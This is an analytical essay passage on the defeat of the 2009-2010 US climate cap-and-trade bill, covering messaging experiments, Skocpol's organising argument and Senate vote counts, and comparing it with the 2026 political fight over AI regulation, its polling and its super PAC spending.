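The best field test came much later, in an experiment that Matthew Goldberg and colleagues at Yale published in 2021. According to The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters, they chose two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta, and randomly picked which postcodes in each would get online advertisements and which would be held out for comparison. The advertisements ran for a month in the summer of 2019 and featured a retired Air Force general, an evangelical academic, the Republican president of a think tank and Inglis. The general, for example, said that rising seas were affecting military bases.

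Grist reported that a software company identified conservatives in the middle of the range of opinion on climate change and showed them the videos as often as possible. People in the advertising group received about seven on average. The researchers surveyed 1,600 people beforehand and a different 1,600 afterwards, half of them in each group. The table gives the percentages who agreed after the campaign.

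| | Advertisements | No advertisements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans: global warming is real | 40 | 33 | 7 |
| Republicans: humans are causing it | 29 | 19 | 10 |
| Republicans: it will harm future generations | 41 | 25 | 16 |
| Democrats: global warming is real | 93 | 87 | 6 |
| Democrats: humans are causing it | 85 | 76 | 9 |

These are large effects for a month of advertising, but they are imprecise. The second survey included 540 Republicans. If about half were in each group, the margin of error on a difference between the groups was about 8 points. It would be larger if people in the same postcode resembled each other, though using data from the earlier survey may have reduced it. The 16-point difference is fairly convincing, but the 7-point difference could be chance.

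Democrats changed almost as much as Republicans on the two questions with figures for both parties. If the videos worked because conservatives trusted conservative messengers, the effect on Democrats should have been smaller. Perhaps Democrats liked hearing conservatives agree with them, or perhaps the videos were good and the messengers mattered less than the theory suggests.

Even if the results are right, they support a different campaign from the one the Alliance ran in 2008. The videos featured no Democrats, and the advertiser aimed them at the most persuadable conservatives, whereas the Alliance bought national airtime. The experiment doesn't show how long the effects lasted or whether they would appear in heavily Republican areas. The researchers also warn that changing people's basic beliefs about the climate doesn't always change their support for policies, and Republican senators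 in 2010 had to vote on a policy.

*Not Getting the Message on Climate?* (Carnes and Henderson 2025) studied a later attempt to use such messages in the field. A nonprofit that promotes conservative solutions to climate change sent out a large mailing of postcards with messages that had worked in earlier survey experiments. PoliSciData reports that the postcards produced no detectable change in attitudes, although the same text changed people's answers when researchers showed it to them in a survey. The most likely explanation is that few people read the postcards. If a message changes the views of 4 percent of its readers but only one recipient in ten reads it, it changes the views of 0.4 percent of recipients, an effect that even a big study would struggle to detect.

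The largest recent test also found small effects when people did pay attention. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first repeated experiments on three widely cited strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that they worked. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six strategies changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. The effects differed little between Democrats and Republicans, although some strategies were meant to appeal to particular groups.

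Neither study repeats Goldberg's experiment, so they do not refute it, and a month of well-made videos may do more than a postcard or one short message. But the two studies make it less likely that the right conservative spokesman could have saved the climate bill through advertising. None of these studies tested a Republican sitting next to a Democrat. If Republicans react against Democratic politicians as strongly as Merkley and Stecula think, Pelosi's presence would have reduced Gingrich's influence on them, and he might have done better alone.

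### The critics who blamed the problem's framing

Other critics thought the message was a bigger problem than the messenger. Michael Shellenberger and Ted Nordhaus, who founded the Breakthrough Institute, made this argument in their essay *The Death of Environmentalism* (2004) and developed it in a book, *Break Through* (2007). They complained that environmentalists treated global warming as a pollution problem and asked people to accept limits. They wanted large public investment in clean energy, which politicians could present as a way to create jobs and make the country richer.

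Nisbet describes a wider group of scholars with similar views, including the climate scientist Mike Hulme and the policy expert Roger Pielke Jr., who argue that environmentalists misdiagnosed climate change as a problem like acid rain or the hole in the ozone layer. Companies already had substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, so a law could require them to switch. Almost the whole economy uses fossil fuels, and good replacements for many uses did not yet exist. Making coal more expensive would help, but these critics doubted it would be enough to bring new technologies into use. Others preferred many smaller measures to one giant bill. Limits on soot, for instance, would affect fewer industries and improve people's health immediately, so they might have met less resistance.

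This is not a very strong criticism of the advertising, because the Alliance's ads about innovation, wind turbines and jobs already followed much of the advice. Skocpol notes that after the defeat, consultants told environmentalists to talk about green jobs, public health and energy independence instead of global warming, although environmentalists had already used such language during the fight over the bill. Voelkel and colleagues' results also suggest that better wording would have gained a few points at most.

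The argument is stronger as a criticism of the policy. Advertisements about wind turbines could not stop opponents from pointing out that a cap raises the price of energy from coal and oil. In February 2009 the same Congress passed an economic recovery act with tens of billions of dollars for clean energy, and three Republican senators voted for it. That suggests investment was easier to pass than a cap, although the act was an emergency measure in a recession and most of its money went to other things. The Alliance and its allies also most wanted a limit on emissions, which investment alone does not set.

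Shellenberger and Nordhaus thought environmentalists were asking Americans to give up too much, but some sociologists thought they were asking for too little change. Robert Brulle, whose study linked public concern to political leaders, objected that this kind of messaging was designed to sell the public limited policies when it should have mobilised people behind more ambitious ones. All three would have expected even a better advertisement for cap and trade to disappoint its donors.

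## Could organised pressure have won the Senate?

Brulle wanted environmentalists to mobilise people instead of selling them a policy, and Skocpol's study centres on a similar complaint. In her account of the push for cap and trade, USCAP negotiated the details of a bill, while the Alliance and other organisations bought advertising that asked the public to approve of climate action in general. Neither effort organised voters in each state around a bill they understood and expected to gain from. Senators therefore saw encouraging national polls, but few had reason to fear their own voters if they let the bill die.

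The Intercept (2021) calls her study the most influential explanation of the defeat and sums it up in one word, "organizing." This summary leaves out her long account of how the Republican Party changed. That account makes it much less clear that organising could have passed the bill in 2010.

### What the bill offered a household

Opponents made specific claims about what the bill would cost voters. Their advertisements called it "cap and tax" and said each family could pay up to $3,100 more a year for gas and electricity, or about $258 a month. The Environmental Protection Agency's estimate was less than $10 a month. But supporters could not win the argument just by correcting the number, because families would still pay more. In Grist, Skocpol recalled a carbon-pricing supporter at Harvard who said it would "only" raise electricity bills by $25 a month, an increase she thought most families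 would find far too high.

The supporters' slogan during the Senate debate, "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security," did not specify what a family would receive. Skocpol partly excuses the copywriters because the climate bills were hard to advertise. Health care reformers could tell the story of a patient whose insurer had refused to pay for treatment, but the climate bills consisted largely of bargains among companies, unions and industries, such as free permits for electricity companies.

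In May 2009, just before the House vote, only 24 percent of Americans told the polling firm Rasmussen that they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Pew's quiz that October had a very similar result, even after both sides had advertised heavily over the summer. Better understanding might not have helped, though, since the people who had heard most about the policy were also the most opposed to it.

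Skocpol therefore wanted a different bill as well as a different campaign. In December 2009 the senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, proposed what its supporters call cap and dividend. The government would sell all the permits instead of giving some away, and would return most of the money to the public in equal payments. A family of four would get about $1,100 a year, so it would come out ahead unless its energy costs rose by more than that. The bill was 39 pages long, compared with more than a thousand for cap and trade.

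Cap and dividend would have been much easier for organisers to explain on a doorstep. But Skocpol does not claim that it could have passed in 2010, because it came late and no large coalition supported it. The Rockefeller Family Fund had spent about $1 million encouraging a dozen or so state groups to work on the idea. The fund also commissioned her study, which is a reason for caution about its closing recommendation of cap and dividend, although she says the fund left the contents to her.

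### How Health Care for America Now worked

HCAN is her main example of what the climate campaign lacked. In early 2008 Atlantic Philanthropies, a large foundation, was choosing between two plans for building support for health care reform. FamiliesUSA, which speaks for health care consumers, proposed to inform people about reform in fifteen battleground states. HCAN proposed to unite existing unions, consumer groups and community organisations in all fifty states behind a list of agreed demands. Atlantic chose HCAN and eventually provided $27 million of HCAN's $47 million budget.

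HCAN required each organisation on its steering committee to assign two employees to the campaign and contribute at least $500,000 in resources, including $100,000 in cash, though some smaller minority-led groups could pay less. It also planned to sign contracts with a lead organisation in each state, so it could hold someone responsible if promised events did not happen. USCAP charged its members $100,000 a year and took up a great deal of their chief executives' time, but the executives spent it negotiating with one another.

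The Alliance concentrated its organisers in the districts of undecided House members. HCAN instead wanted a presence in almost every Democratic district, because it expected some members who said they supported reform to lose their nerve.

HCAN's best-known demand was the "public option," a government insurance plan that people could choose instead of a private one. This appealed to activists on the left without requiring Congress to abolish private insurance, which it would not have done. HCAN could therefore mobilise those activists while supporting the same general plan as the Democratic leadership.

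Its big test came in January 2010, when the Republican Scott Brown unexpectedly won a Senate special election in Massachusetts. The Democrats lost their sixtieth vote, and many of them wanted to drop health care reform. But the Senate had already passed its version on Christmas Eve. The House could approve that version, and both chambers could then amend it through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

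HCAN gave up its demand for the public option and urged Democrats to pass the bill. Its local groups pressed House members, especially those in their first term, and helped persuade Democratic senators to use reconciliation. The law passed in March. When the climate bill ran into trouble that spring, Skocpol writes, there was no comparable network to keep pushing for it.

This account of HCAN's influence is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Skocpol relies heavily on a book by Richard Kirsch, who led HCAN, and on an evaluation prepared for Atlantic, its largest funder. People who had worked on the law in Washington, especially in the Senate, dismissed HCAN's efforts when she and a colleague interviewed them. She thinks they "probably" owed their victory partly to HCAN anyway. Insiders may well underrate outside pressure. But HCAN's effect is hard to measure because it tried to work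 in nearly every Democratic district, which left few for comparison. The Alliance's effect can't be measured for the same reason.

HCAN also had an easier task in its final stage than climate organisers would have had. It was asking Democrats to finish a bill that 60 senators had already voted for, whereas the Senate had never passed a climate bill.

### The climate campaign's organisers

The Alliance did some organising on climate through its own field staff, but Skocpol complains that the campaign "airlifted" these organisers into states to arrange events for the media. HCAN instead worked through local organisations whose members already knew one another and whose leaders would still be there after the vote.

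Timing was probably just as important. HCAN had money for organising from early 2008, a year before Obama took office, and used the time to build trust between groups and test its messages. The Alliance hired most of its field staff in spring 2009, when the House was already considering Waxman-Markey.

Lack of money does not explain the delay. After the 2007 strategy paper *Design to Win*, several foundations committed more than $1.1 billion over five years to ClimateWorks for work worldwide. Skocpol finds that the new climate money in the United States went mainly to experts, lobbying, negotiation and public education. A small fraction of that money could have paid for an organisation the size of HCAN.

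The most serious attempt to correct this was Clean Energy Works, a coalition that the Alliance's Action Fund joined in 2009. Paul Tewes, a well-regarded field organiser from Obama's presidential campaign, led it. It reportedly placed about 200 organisers in 28 states in the Midwest, West and South, but it only started after the House vote. When opponents filled town hall meetings that August, Clean Energy Works was still setting up and held only a few events.

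The new coalition also reportedly spent about $50 million on advertising during the Senate debate, according to Skocpol. It is hard to believe the coalition spent that much alone, because the Alliance and three of the largest environmental groups together spent less on advertising in all of 2009. Most likely, the $50 million includes advertisements that member groups paid for themselves, and the coalition spent much less in its own name. If so, adding the $50 million to the Alliance's advertising budget would count some of the money twice. Adding together the two groups' organisers may also count some people twice, since the Alliance also reported working in 28 states.

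Some local environmentalists had another reason to stay at home. A reader of Skocpol's draft in one important state told her that many activists there thought the bill was too weak to be worth rallying for. HCAN had faced similar doubts on the left and had spent two years keeping sceptics involved, but the climate campaign did little of this work.

### The pressure on Republicans

Opponents of the bill did build an organised local movement. The Tea Party began in February 2009, after Rick Santelli, a commentator on the financial news channel CNBC, angrily attacked the new administration's plan to help struggling homeowners. It grew to about 900 local groups that met regularly. National organisations such as Americans for Prosperity, which the Koch brothers funded, encouraged the protests. Wealthy donors also helped pay for primary challenges to Republicans they considered too willing to compromise.

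Primary challenges mattered more to Republican senators than the arguments at town hall meetings. A senator from a safely Republican state had little to fear from Democrats in November, but could lose the party's nomination to someone more conservative. Senator Bob Bennett of Utah lost the nomination in May 2010, and Representative Bob Inglis of South Carolina lost his the next month. John McCain faced a primary challenge from J.D. Hayworth, a conservative radio host, just when environmentalists needed McCain's help. Skocpol also cites Mike Castle of Delaware, who had supported cap and trade in the House, but he lost his primary in September, after Reid had given up on the bill.

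David Roberts, who covered the climate bill for Grist, thinks environmentalists mistook favourable polls for a constituency. Large majorities may say they like clean air, but people who say so in a poll won't necessarily attend a town hall meeting or write to a member of Congress. He compares this with gun control, where the National Rifle Association regularly defeated measures that most people supported. In his view, conservative donors and activists concentrated on changing the Republican Party and did not need to change the whole public's opinions.

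Republicans had been moving away from Democrats on environmental votes long before the Tea Party existed. The League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 by how often they vote for environmental measures. By Skocpol's calculation, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican was 29 points in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010, so most of the change came in the 1990s. USCAP had assumed that Republicans would follow big companies, but by 2009 many Republicans were more worried about conservative activists.

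She uses the same scores to argue that McCain had deserted the environmentalists by 2007. This is less convincing, because the League counts a missed vote as a vote against the environment, and McCain was away running for president for much of 2007 and 2008.

Conservative news coverage had also changed before the We campaign began. Skocpol cites the political scientist Frederick Mayer, who found that Fox News broadcast 39 stories on climate change in 2006 and 190 in 2007. From February 2007 the channel increasingly presented climate science as a hoax and Gore as a radical, while ABC continued to report the science as settled. This could help explain why Republicans' belief in warming fell before the financial crisis, though Fox may also have been giving its viewers what they already wanted to hear.

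### The Senate talks

Supporters still had some reason for optimism at the start of 2009. A cap-and-trade bill by McCain and Joe Lieberman had won 43 Senate votes in 2003, including six from Republicans. A revised version got only 38 in 2005, but the Climate Security Act got 48 in June 2008. Its supporters said that at least six absent senators would also have voted for it, for a total of 54. When Democrats gained seats that November, 60 votes seemed within reach, as long as sympathetic Republicans didn't withdraw their support.

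In the autumn of 2009 three senators began looking for a compromise: John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat; Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican; and Lieberman, by then an independent who sat with the Democrats. They offered more offshore drilling and support for nuclear power in exchange for a limit on carbon emissions. Roberts writes that environmentalists expected senators like Graham and McCain to make it politically safer for other moderate Republicans to vote for a bill.

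Obama's advisers wanted to see Senate votes before committing the president. When advocates of cap and trade asked for more help, his chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, told them "to get me some Republicans," as one advocate remembered it. The White House had helped round up the last votes in the House in June 2009, but support in the Senate never came close enough to a majority for it to do the same there.

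The concessions meant to attract Republicans and oil companies also drove away allies on the left. By the spring of 2010 the negotiators were willing to take away the Environmental Protection Agency's power to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, the Sierra Club and Bill McKibben's 350.org objected strongly. They feared losing that power in exchange for a weak law.

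On 20 April BP's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, causing a huge oil spill. The spill made it much harder to offer more offshore drilling to senators from oil states. Some on the left thought environmentalists should have used the disaster to start mass protests against the oil industry, but Skocpol doubts anyone could have organised them without months of preparation.

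Graham left the talks a few days later, complaining that Democratic leaders planned to take up immigration first. Skocpol considers this a pretext. Kerry and Lieberman published their bill in May without a Republican partner.

In July Fred Krupp, head of the Environmental Defense Fund, made a last attempt to win back McCain. Krupp told Eric Pooley that McCain might change his mind if Obama appealed to him personally. Skocpol finds this thoroughly implausible, because McCain still had a primary to win and had just watched other Republicans lose theirs. Reid gave up later that month, so senators never voted on the compromise or on narrower alternatives, including one covering only electric utilities.

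### Counting to sixty

The arithmetic strongly supports the view that no campaign could have saved the bill. If each party had split in the Senate as it did in the House, about ten of the 60 senators on the Democratic side would have voted no and one or two Republicans would have voted yes, leaving the bill eight or nine votes short of 60. Organisers would have had to win over nearly all of the Democrats voting no. After Brown's victory, the bill would have needed at least one Republican vote even if every Democrat had supported it.

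The Democrats whose votes were missing, most of them from coal and oil states, would also have been very hard to organise against. HCAN could tell a family in such a state that reform would help it get insurance, but a climate organiser would have had to ask the same family to demand a law that might raise its electricity bill and close a local mine. Unions might have helped, as they did with health care, but those with members in the coal industry had good reason to side with the companies.

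Under cap and dividend, a payment of $1,100 a year would have made the organiser's job easier. But the policy would also have removed the free permits that helped win over companies and their representatives in Congress. Skocpol expects carbon-heavy industries to fight hard against it for this reason, so it could have lost votes in the Senate even if it was easier to sell to voters.

Some supporters of the climate bill blamed its failure on the time spent on health care. Dan Lashof of NRDC wrote shortly after Reid's decision that Obama should have put climate first. Skocpol replies that the climate bill moved faster than health care in 2009, passing the House in June, and that Congress worked on both bills throughout the year. She thinks the delays were limited to short periods in particular committees.

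Her reply is convincing for the House but weaker for the Senate. Democrats had 60 votes there for only part of 2009, and they used that time to pass health care on Christmas Eve. Less than four weeks later, Brown won his election. If the Senate had taken up climate first, it could at least have voted on the bill while Democrats held 60 seats. The bill would probably still have failed, because so many Democrats from coal and oil states opposed it.

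Skocpol accepts much of this. She calls the failure unsurprising in one respect, given the sixty-vote rule and the regional split among Democrats, and says the real surprise was that the bill passed even one chamber. Her study is therefore better evidence that bargaining with companies was not enough than that local pressure would have made up the difference. If an organisation like HCAN had started in 2007, it might have kept the support of several wavering Democrats and forced a Senate vote, but it is much harder to see where the last few votes would have come from.

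### The reply that fifty-one votes were enough

Joe Romm of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thought the bill had come closer to passing than this. Skocpol reports in Grist that he insisted that 51 senators supported it and that Obama could have made Congress pass it through reconciliation. That number is believable because it matches the estimate based on the House vote. But senators who supported the bill did not necessarily support using reconciliation to get around the sixty-vote rule.

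Skocpol answered by pointing to a vote in April 2009, when more than two dozen Democrats joined Republicans in ruling out reconciliation, which would have let climate legislation pass with a simple majority. Some probably wanted to protect the Senate's rules. Others, she suspects, liked to support reform in public while knowing that the 60-vote rule would keep it from passing. Under a simple majority, a coal-state Democrat's vote might decide the outcome, and voters at home could blame that senator for it.

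That vote may have been the best opportunity for organised pressure. Fifty-eight senators then sat with the Democrats, so at most 33 of them can have been willing to use reconciliation. With the vice president breaking ties, supporters needed 50, or at least 17 more. That is a lot of senators to persuade, but all 17 could have come from the Democrats, whose party had promised to act on climate. However, few people outside Washington are likely to have heard of the vote, and the Alliance was only starting to send organisers into the states.

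Pooley, who by 2013 was a vice president of the Environmental Defense Fund, suggested that a team with a good plan can lose by carrying it out badly. Skocpol replied that USCAP's plan was itself the problem, because it depended on Republicans who were no longer willing to bargain.

Roberts agreed with much of her study. He thought the failure to fight back in the summer of 2009 was a fateful mistake, and that environmentalists had wasted enormous effort complaining about Obama, who could not have changed the result. But he thought the defeat was less predictable than she did. He wrote that if the recession had come later or the Senate had dropped the sixty-vote rule, the bill would have passed and people would be praising USCAP's strategy. He also thought she exaggerated how foolish environmental leaders had been, since many other people in 2006 and 2007 expected politics to become more moderate.

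His warning about hindsight is a good one, though dropping the sixty-vote rule would have been a very large change. The April vote suggests that most senators did not want to make even a limited exception for climate. In Grist (2010), Roberts had put more of the blame on the Senate itself. He argued that the Senate's failure to act did not prove the environmental movement incompetent, and he rejected calls to fire its leaders for naivety.

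Skocpol had observed that each group tended to explain the defeat in a way that supported what it already favoured. Roberts thought she was as prone to this as anyone, since she studied popular movements and concluded that the campaign needed one. She may still be right, but this is a reason to test her argument on other cases.

### California's Proposition 23

The first such case is the defeat of Proposition 23 in November 2010, four months after Reid gave up. The measure would have suspended California's climate law until the state's unemployment rate, then about 12 percent, fell to 5.5 percent for a full year. Voters rejected it on the same day that Republicans won control of the House of Representatives, so it was possible to win a fight over climate policy in a bad economy.

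The result also fits Skocpol's argument, but the law's defenders had both more money and thousands of volunteers, so it is hard to tell whether the organising or the advertising mattered more. California was also a favourable place for them, with a large Democratic majority and little coal.

The rules also helped the law's defenders, because people who are unsure about a ballot measure often vote no, and a "no" vote kept the climate law in place. In the Senate, uncertainty favoured the bill's opponents, because a bill that senators could not agree on died. Proposition 23 is good evidence that organisers and donors could defend an existing climate law in a friendly state. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could have won over senators from Indiana or West Virginia.

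### The 2022 climate law

In 2013, Nathaniel Loewentheil of Yale Law School wrote that the climate movement had not fully recovered from the defeat or found a new common strategy. Congress passed its first very large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. The law mainly offered tax credits and other subsidies for clean energy, electric cars and factories, and it did not cap emissions.

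Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022 through reconciliation, which many of them had rejected for cap and trade in 2009. The procedure covers measures that mainly affect federal spending or revenue, so it suited the law's subsidies. The Senate was evenly divided, no Republican voted for the law, and the vice president broke the tie. The law would have fallen ten votes short of the sixty that cap and trade needed.

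This supports the view that the Senate's rules and the unpopularity of higher energy prices were the main obstacles in 2010. It also supports part of Skocpol's argument, that Democrats would need to get around the sixty-vote rule and that a bill should offer people benefits they could see. But she wanted equal payments to everyone, whereas a tax credit for an electric car is worth nothing to a family that can't afford the car.

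The evidence on organising is more mixed. Harvard's Belfer Center contrasts the 2022 law with Waxman-Markey, which it says failed because an "insider strategy" did not build a broad enough coalition. But the final agreement on the 2022 law came from private talks between Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, and Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, a major coal state. Manchin had enormous power because the party needed every Democratic vote. Those talks look more like USCAP's politics than HCAN's.

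Activists still had a part in the agreement. The Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate campaigners, had long attacked Manchin from the left. Washington Monthly reports that it still endorsed the agreement quickly, saying that Congress should pass any package that had the support of 50 senators and cut emissions by 40 percent by 2030. HCAN made a similar decision in 2010 when it dropped the public option. ExxonMobil's chief executive also welcomed the agreement, on the same day that Sunrise attacked his company on Twitter. In 2010, by contrast, the groups to the left of USCAP grew more hostile to the Senate compromise as it neared its end.

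Sunrise and similar groups may also have made climate a higher priority for Democrats before the talks began, but their influence is hard to separate from other changes. By 2022 clean energy was much cheaper than in 2010, and Democratic voters were more worried about the climate.

The climate law needed only a simple majority to pass, which also made it easier to undo. In July 2025 Republicans, who now controlled Congress and the presidency, used reconciliation to end or shorten many of its subsidies. Skocpol had hoped that a climate law would create its own defenders, as Social Security did by giving older Americans a reason to vote and lobby for it. The companies and households that received the climate subsidies lacked the influence to save them, perhaps because the law was only three years old and relatively few families had benefited directly. Republicans had also tried to use reconciliation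 in 2017 to repeal much of the health care law that HCAN fought for, after millions of people had gained insurance, but they failed in the Senate by one vote.

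## How the fight over AI policy in 2026 compares

Supporters of AI regulation in 2026 faced the same sixty-vote Senate rule that Gore's donors did, but much else was different. A few states had already passed laws, the industry was openly divided, and the main pro-regulation network reported spending more on the November elections than its main rival did.

### Widespread worry and low salience

In a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

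The eight in ten figure is less impressive than it looks, because people could agree without giving anything up. Most of them also called economic growth highly important. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found similarly mixed views that month. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people and wanted to slow development down, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Opponents of regulation can use the fear of falling behind China much as opponents of cap and trade used the price of electricity.

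Very few Americans consider AI the country's biggest problem. When Gallup asked them to name the most important one in September 2026, only 1 percent named the advancement of computers or technology, the same share that named the environment and climate change (*Most Important Problem*). Some people who fear losing their jobs to AI may have answered "unemployment" instead, but only 1 percent gave that answer too.

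Polls that ask about AI directly get much higher numbers. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), half of Americans were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. About as many were very concerned about people being unable to find jobs (48 percent), and far more about petrol and energy prices (74 percent). Global warming did worse in 2009, when it came last on Pew's list of priorities, though Pew asked a different question then.

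In April, 6 percent of senior congressional staff put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93 percent named inflation, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). They may have underestimated the issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in November, though not the most important issue.

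### What people dislike about data centres

People can oppose data centres without fearing advanced AI. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed building data centres in their communities. When the researchers asked why, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry.

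Voters approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that November. Energy bills had been one of the climate campaign's worst problems, but now they helped supporters of restrictions, because many people blamed the AI industry for their higher bills.

But refusing a data centre gives a town no say over how an AI lab tests its models. A company could also satisfy many of these voters by paying for its own power and using less water, without accepting any rules on dangerous AI.

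### The parties are closer together, for now

The table shows the percentage of respondents who gave each answer in the AP-NORC poll, the August data centre survey, and an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the October results.

| Answer | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
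| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 64 | about 75 | about 50 |
| AI is bad for society (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 57 | 63 | 47 |
| There is a high risk that AI causes human extinction (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 33 | 40 | 24 |
| Oppose data centres in their community (August survey) | 65 | 76 | 52 |

These gaps range from 16 to about 25 points. In April 2008, when Gore's couch advertisements were on television, the parties were 34 points apart on whether the earth was warming. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but AI seems to divide the parties less. Pew Research Center (2026) also found in July that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

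This could change quickly. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax," and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats across the country winning after campaigning against the technology industry. If Merkley and Stecula are right that Republicans react against Democratic messages, Republicans could become less worried about AI as more Democrats talk about it. Unlike in Gore's time, some of the most prominent warnings come from the heads of AI companies, whom Republicans have less reason to see as political opponents.

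### State laws and the attempt to override them

The two main political networks in the AI fight disagreed about whether Congress should adopt national rules that override state laws, as UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* explains. The Trump administration also wanted a single federal framework, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. The networks were not divided over one bill like Waxman-Markey, which an organiser could ask a voter to support in 2009.

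California, Colorado and New York already had AI laws. The legal publisher Mondaq reported in April 2026 that New York's RAISE Act, which applies to frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some federal proposals were much narrower, such as legislation introduced by Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (September 2026). Trump called it a "constitution" by which the companies would police themselves. USCAP's companies had asked Congress to regulate them, whereas this accord makes it easier to argue that Congress doesn't need to act.

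When the Senate deadlocked over climate legislation in 2010, the country was left with no federal limit on carbon emissions. If it deadlocks over AI, the state laws will stay in force, because a bill to override them would normally need 60 votes too. Supporters of regulation are therefore partly defending existing laws, as Californians did when they protected their climate law against Proposition 23. They could also bargain with the industry, which needs a federal law, by accepting one national system in return for strict rules.

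The public seems to prefer national rules. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey from February and March, 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15 percent wanted the states to, and a third were not sure. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. But people who want the federal government to lead may not want it to replace a state law with something weaker.

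### What the two political networks bought

Both networks work mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support candidates who favour light national regulation. Public First, with its nonprofit Public First Action, supports candidates who want stricter rules.

The table combines figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), and Scripps News's *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

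| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million in late 2025 | $80 million before the election |
| Spent on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Public First's spending figure is self-reported and may include much more than election advertising. The Intercept's analysis of federal filings, as summarised by HR NEWS, found that the two networks together spent only $50.7 million on primaries. Just 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million of the primary total, according to UA.News. If the two counts cover the same kind of spending, Public First spent about $23 million on primaries, a little over a third of the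 total it reports.

Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its better record of wins doesn't show that its money was more effective. Some of those candidates may also disappoint its donors. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and another top beneficiary, wants "federal guardrails."

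The Bores race was the clearest direct contest between Leading the Future and Public First. Bores had written New York's AI law, and Leading the Future spent money to keep him out of Congress. Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him, almost a quarter of its reported total, and he still lost. We can't tell from one race whether the advertising had any effect, but it is hard to blame his loss on a lack of money.

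Public First did better with Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two other state laws and both won seats in the House. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that opposes candidates backed by the AI industry, spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana, who both lost. Flint lost despite more than $500,000 from Leading the Future's Republican arm, but Democrats were winning in many places that year.

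The Alliance's $115 million was more than Public First spent on these elections, even before adjusting for inflation, but Public First spent its money on influencing who would be elected to vote on AI policy. This approach avoids having to change national opinion, which is slow, but a candidate who wins with the campaign's support still has to persuade colleagues it did not help elect.

### Advertisements that hardly mention AI

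Much of this advertising could not have made anyone more worried about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes an advertisement for Maloy, one of Public First's candidates, that used Trump's words: "Celeste Maloy will never let you down." Another, for an Oregon Democrat, praised her for standing up to drug companies. This makes sense if the purpose is to win a seat, because few voters choose a candidate for her views on AI.

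Public First's first announced advertisements did concern technology. Birnbaum reports in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that they promoted two Republican senators: Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, for restricting exports of AI chips, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, for her work on children's online safety.

Both networks also have separate committees for supporting Republicans and Democrats. A Republican voter can hear that a Republican senator is tough on China without seeing a Democrat in the same ad. This fits the research on party cues better than the Alliance's approach of pairing Republicans with Democrats. However, several Republicans whom Public First supported lost.

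Leading the Future's large budget may have helped its opponents raise money, as Gore's $300 million did for the coal industry. The group announced $140 million in commitments, and its attack on Bores mobilised AI safety advocates, according to NDTV Profit. When Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gave Public First Action $20 million in February, it complained that "vast resources" had gone to the other side.

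### Donors who own part of the industry

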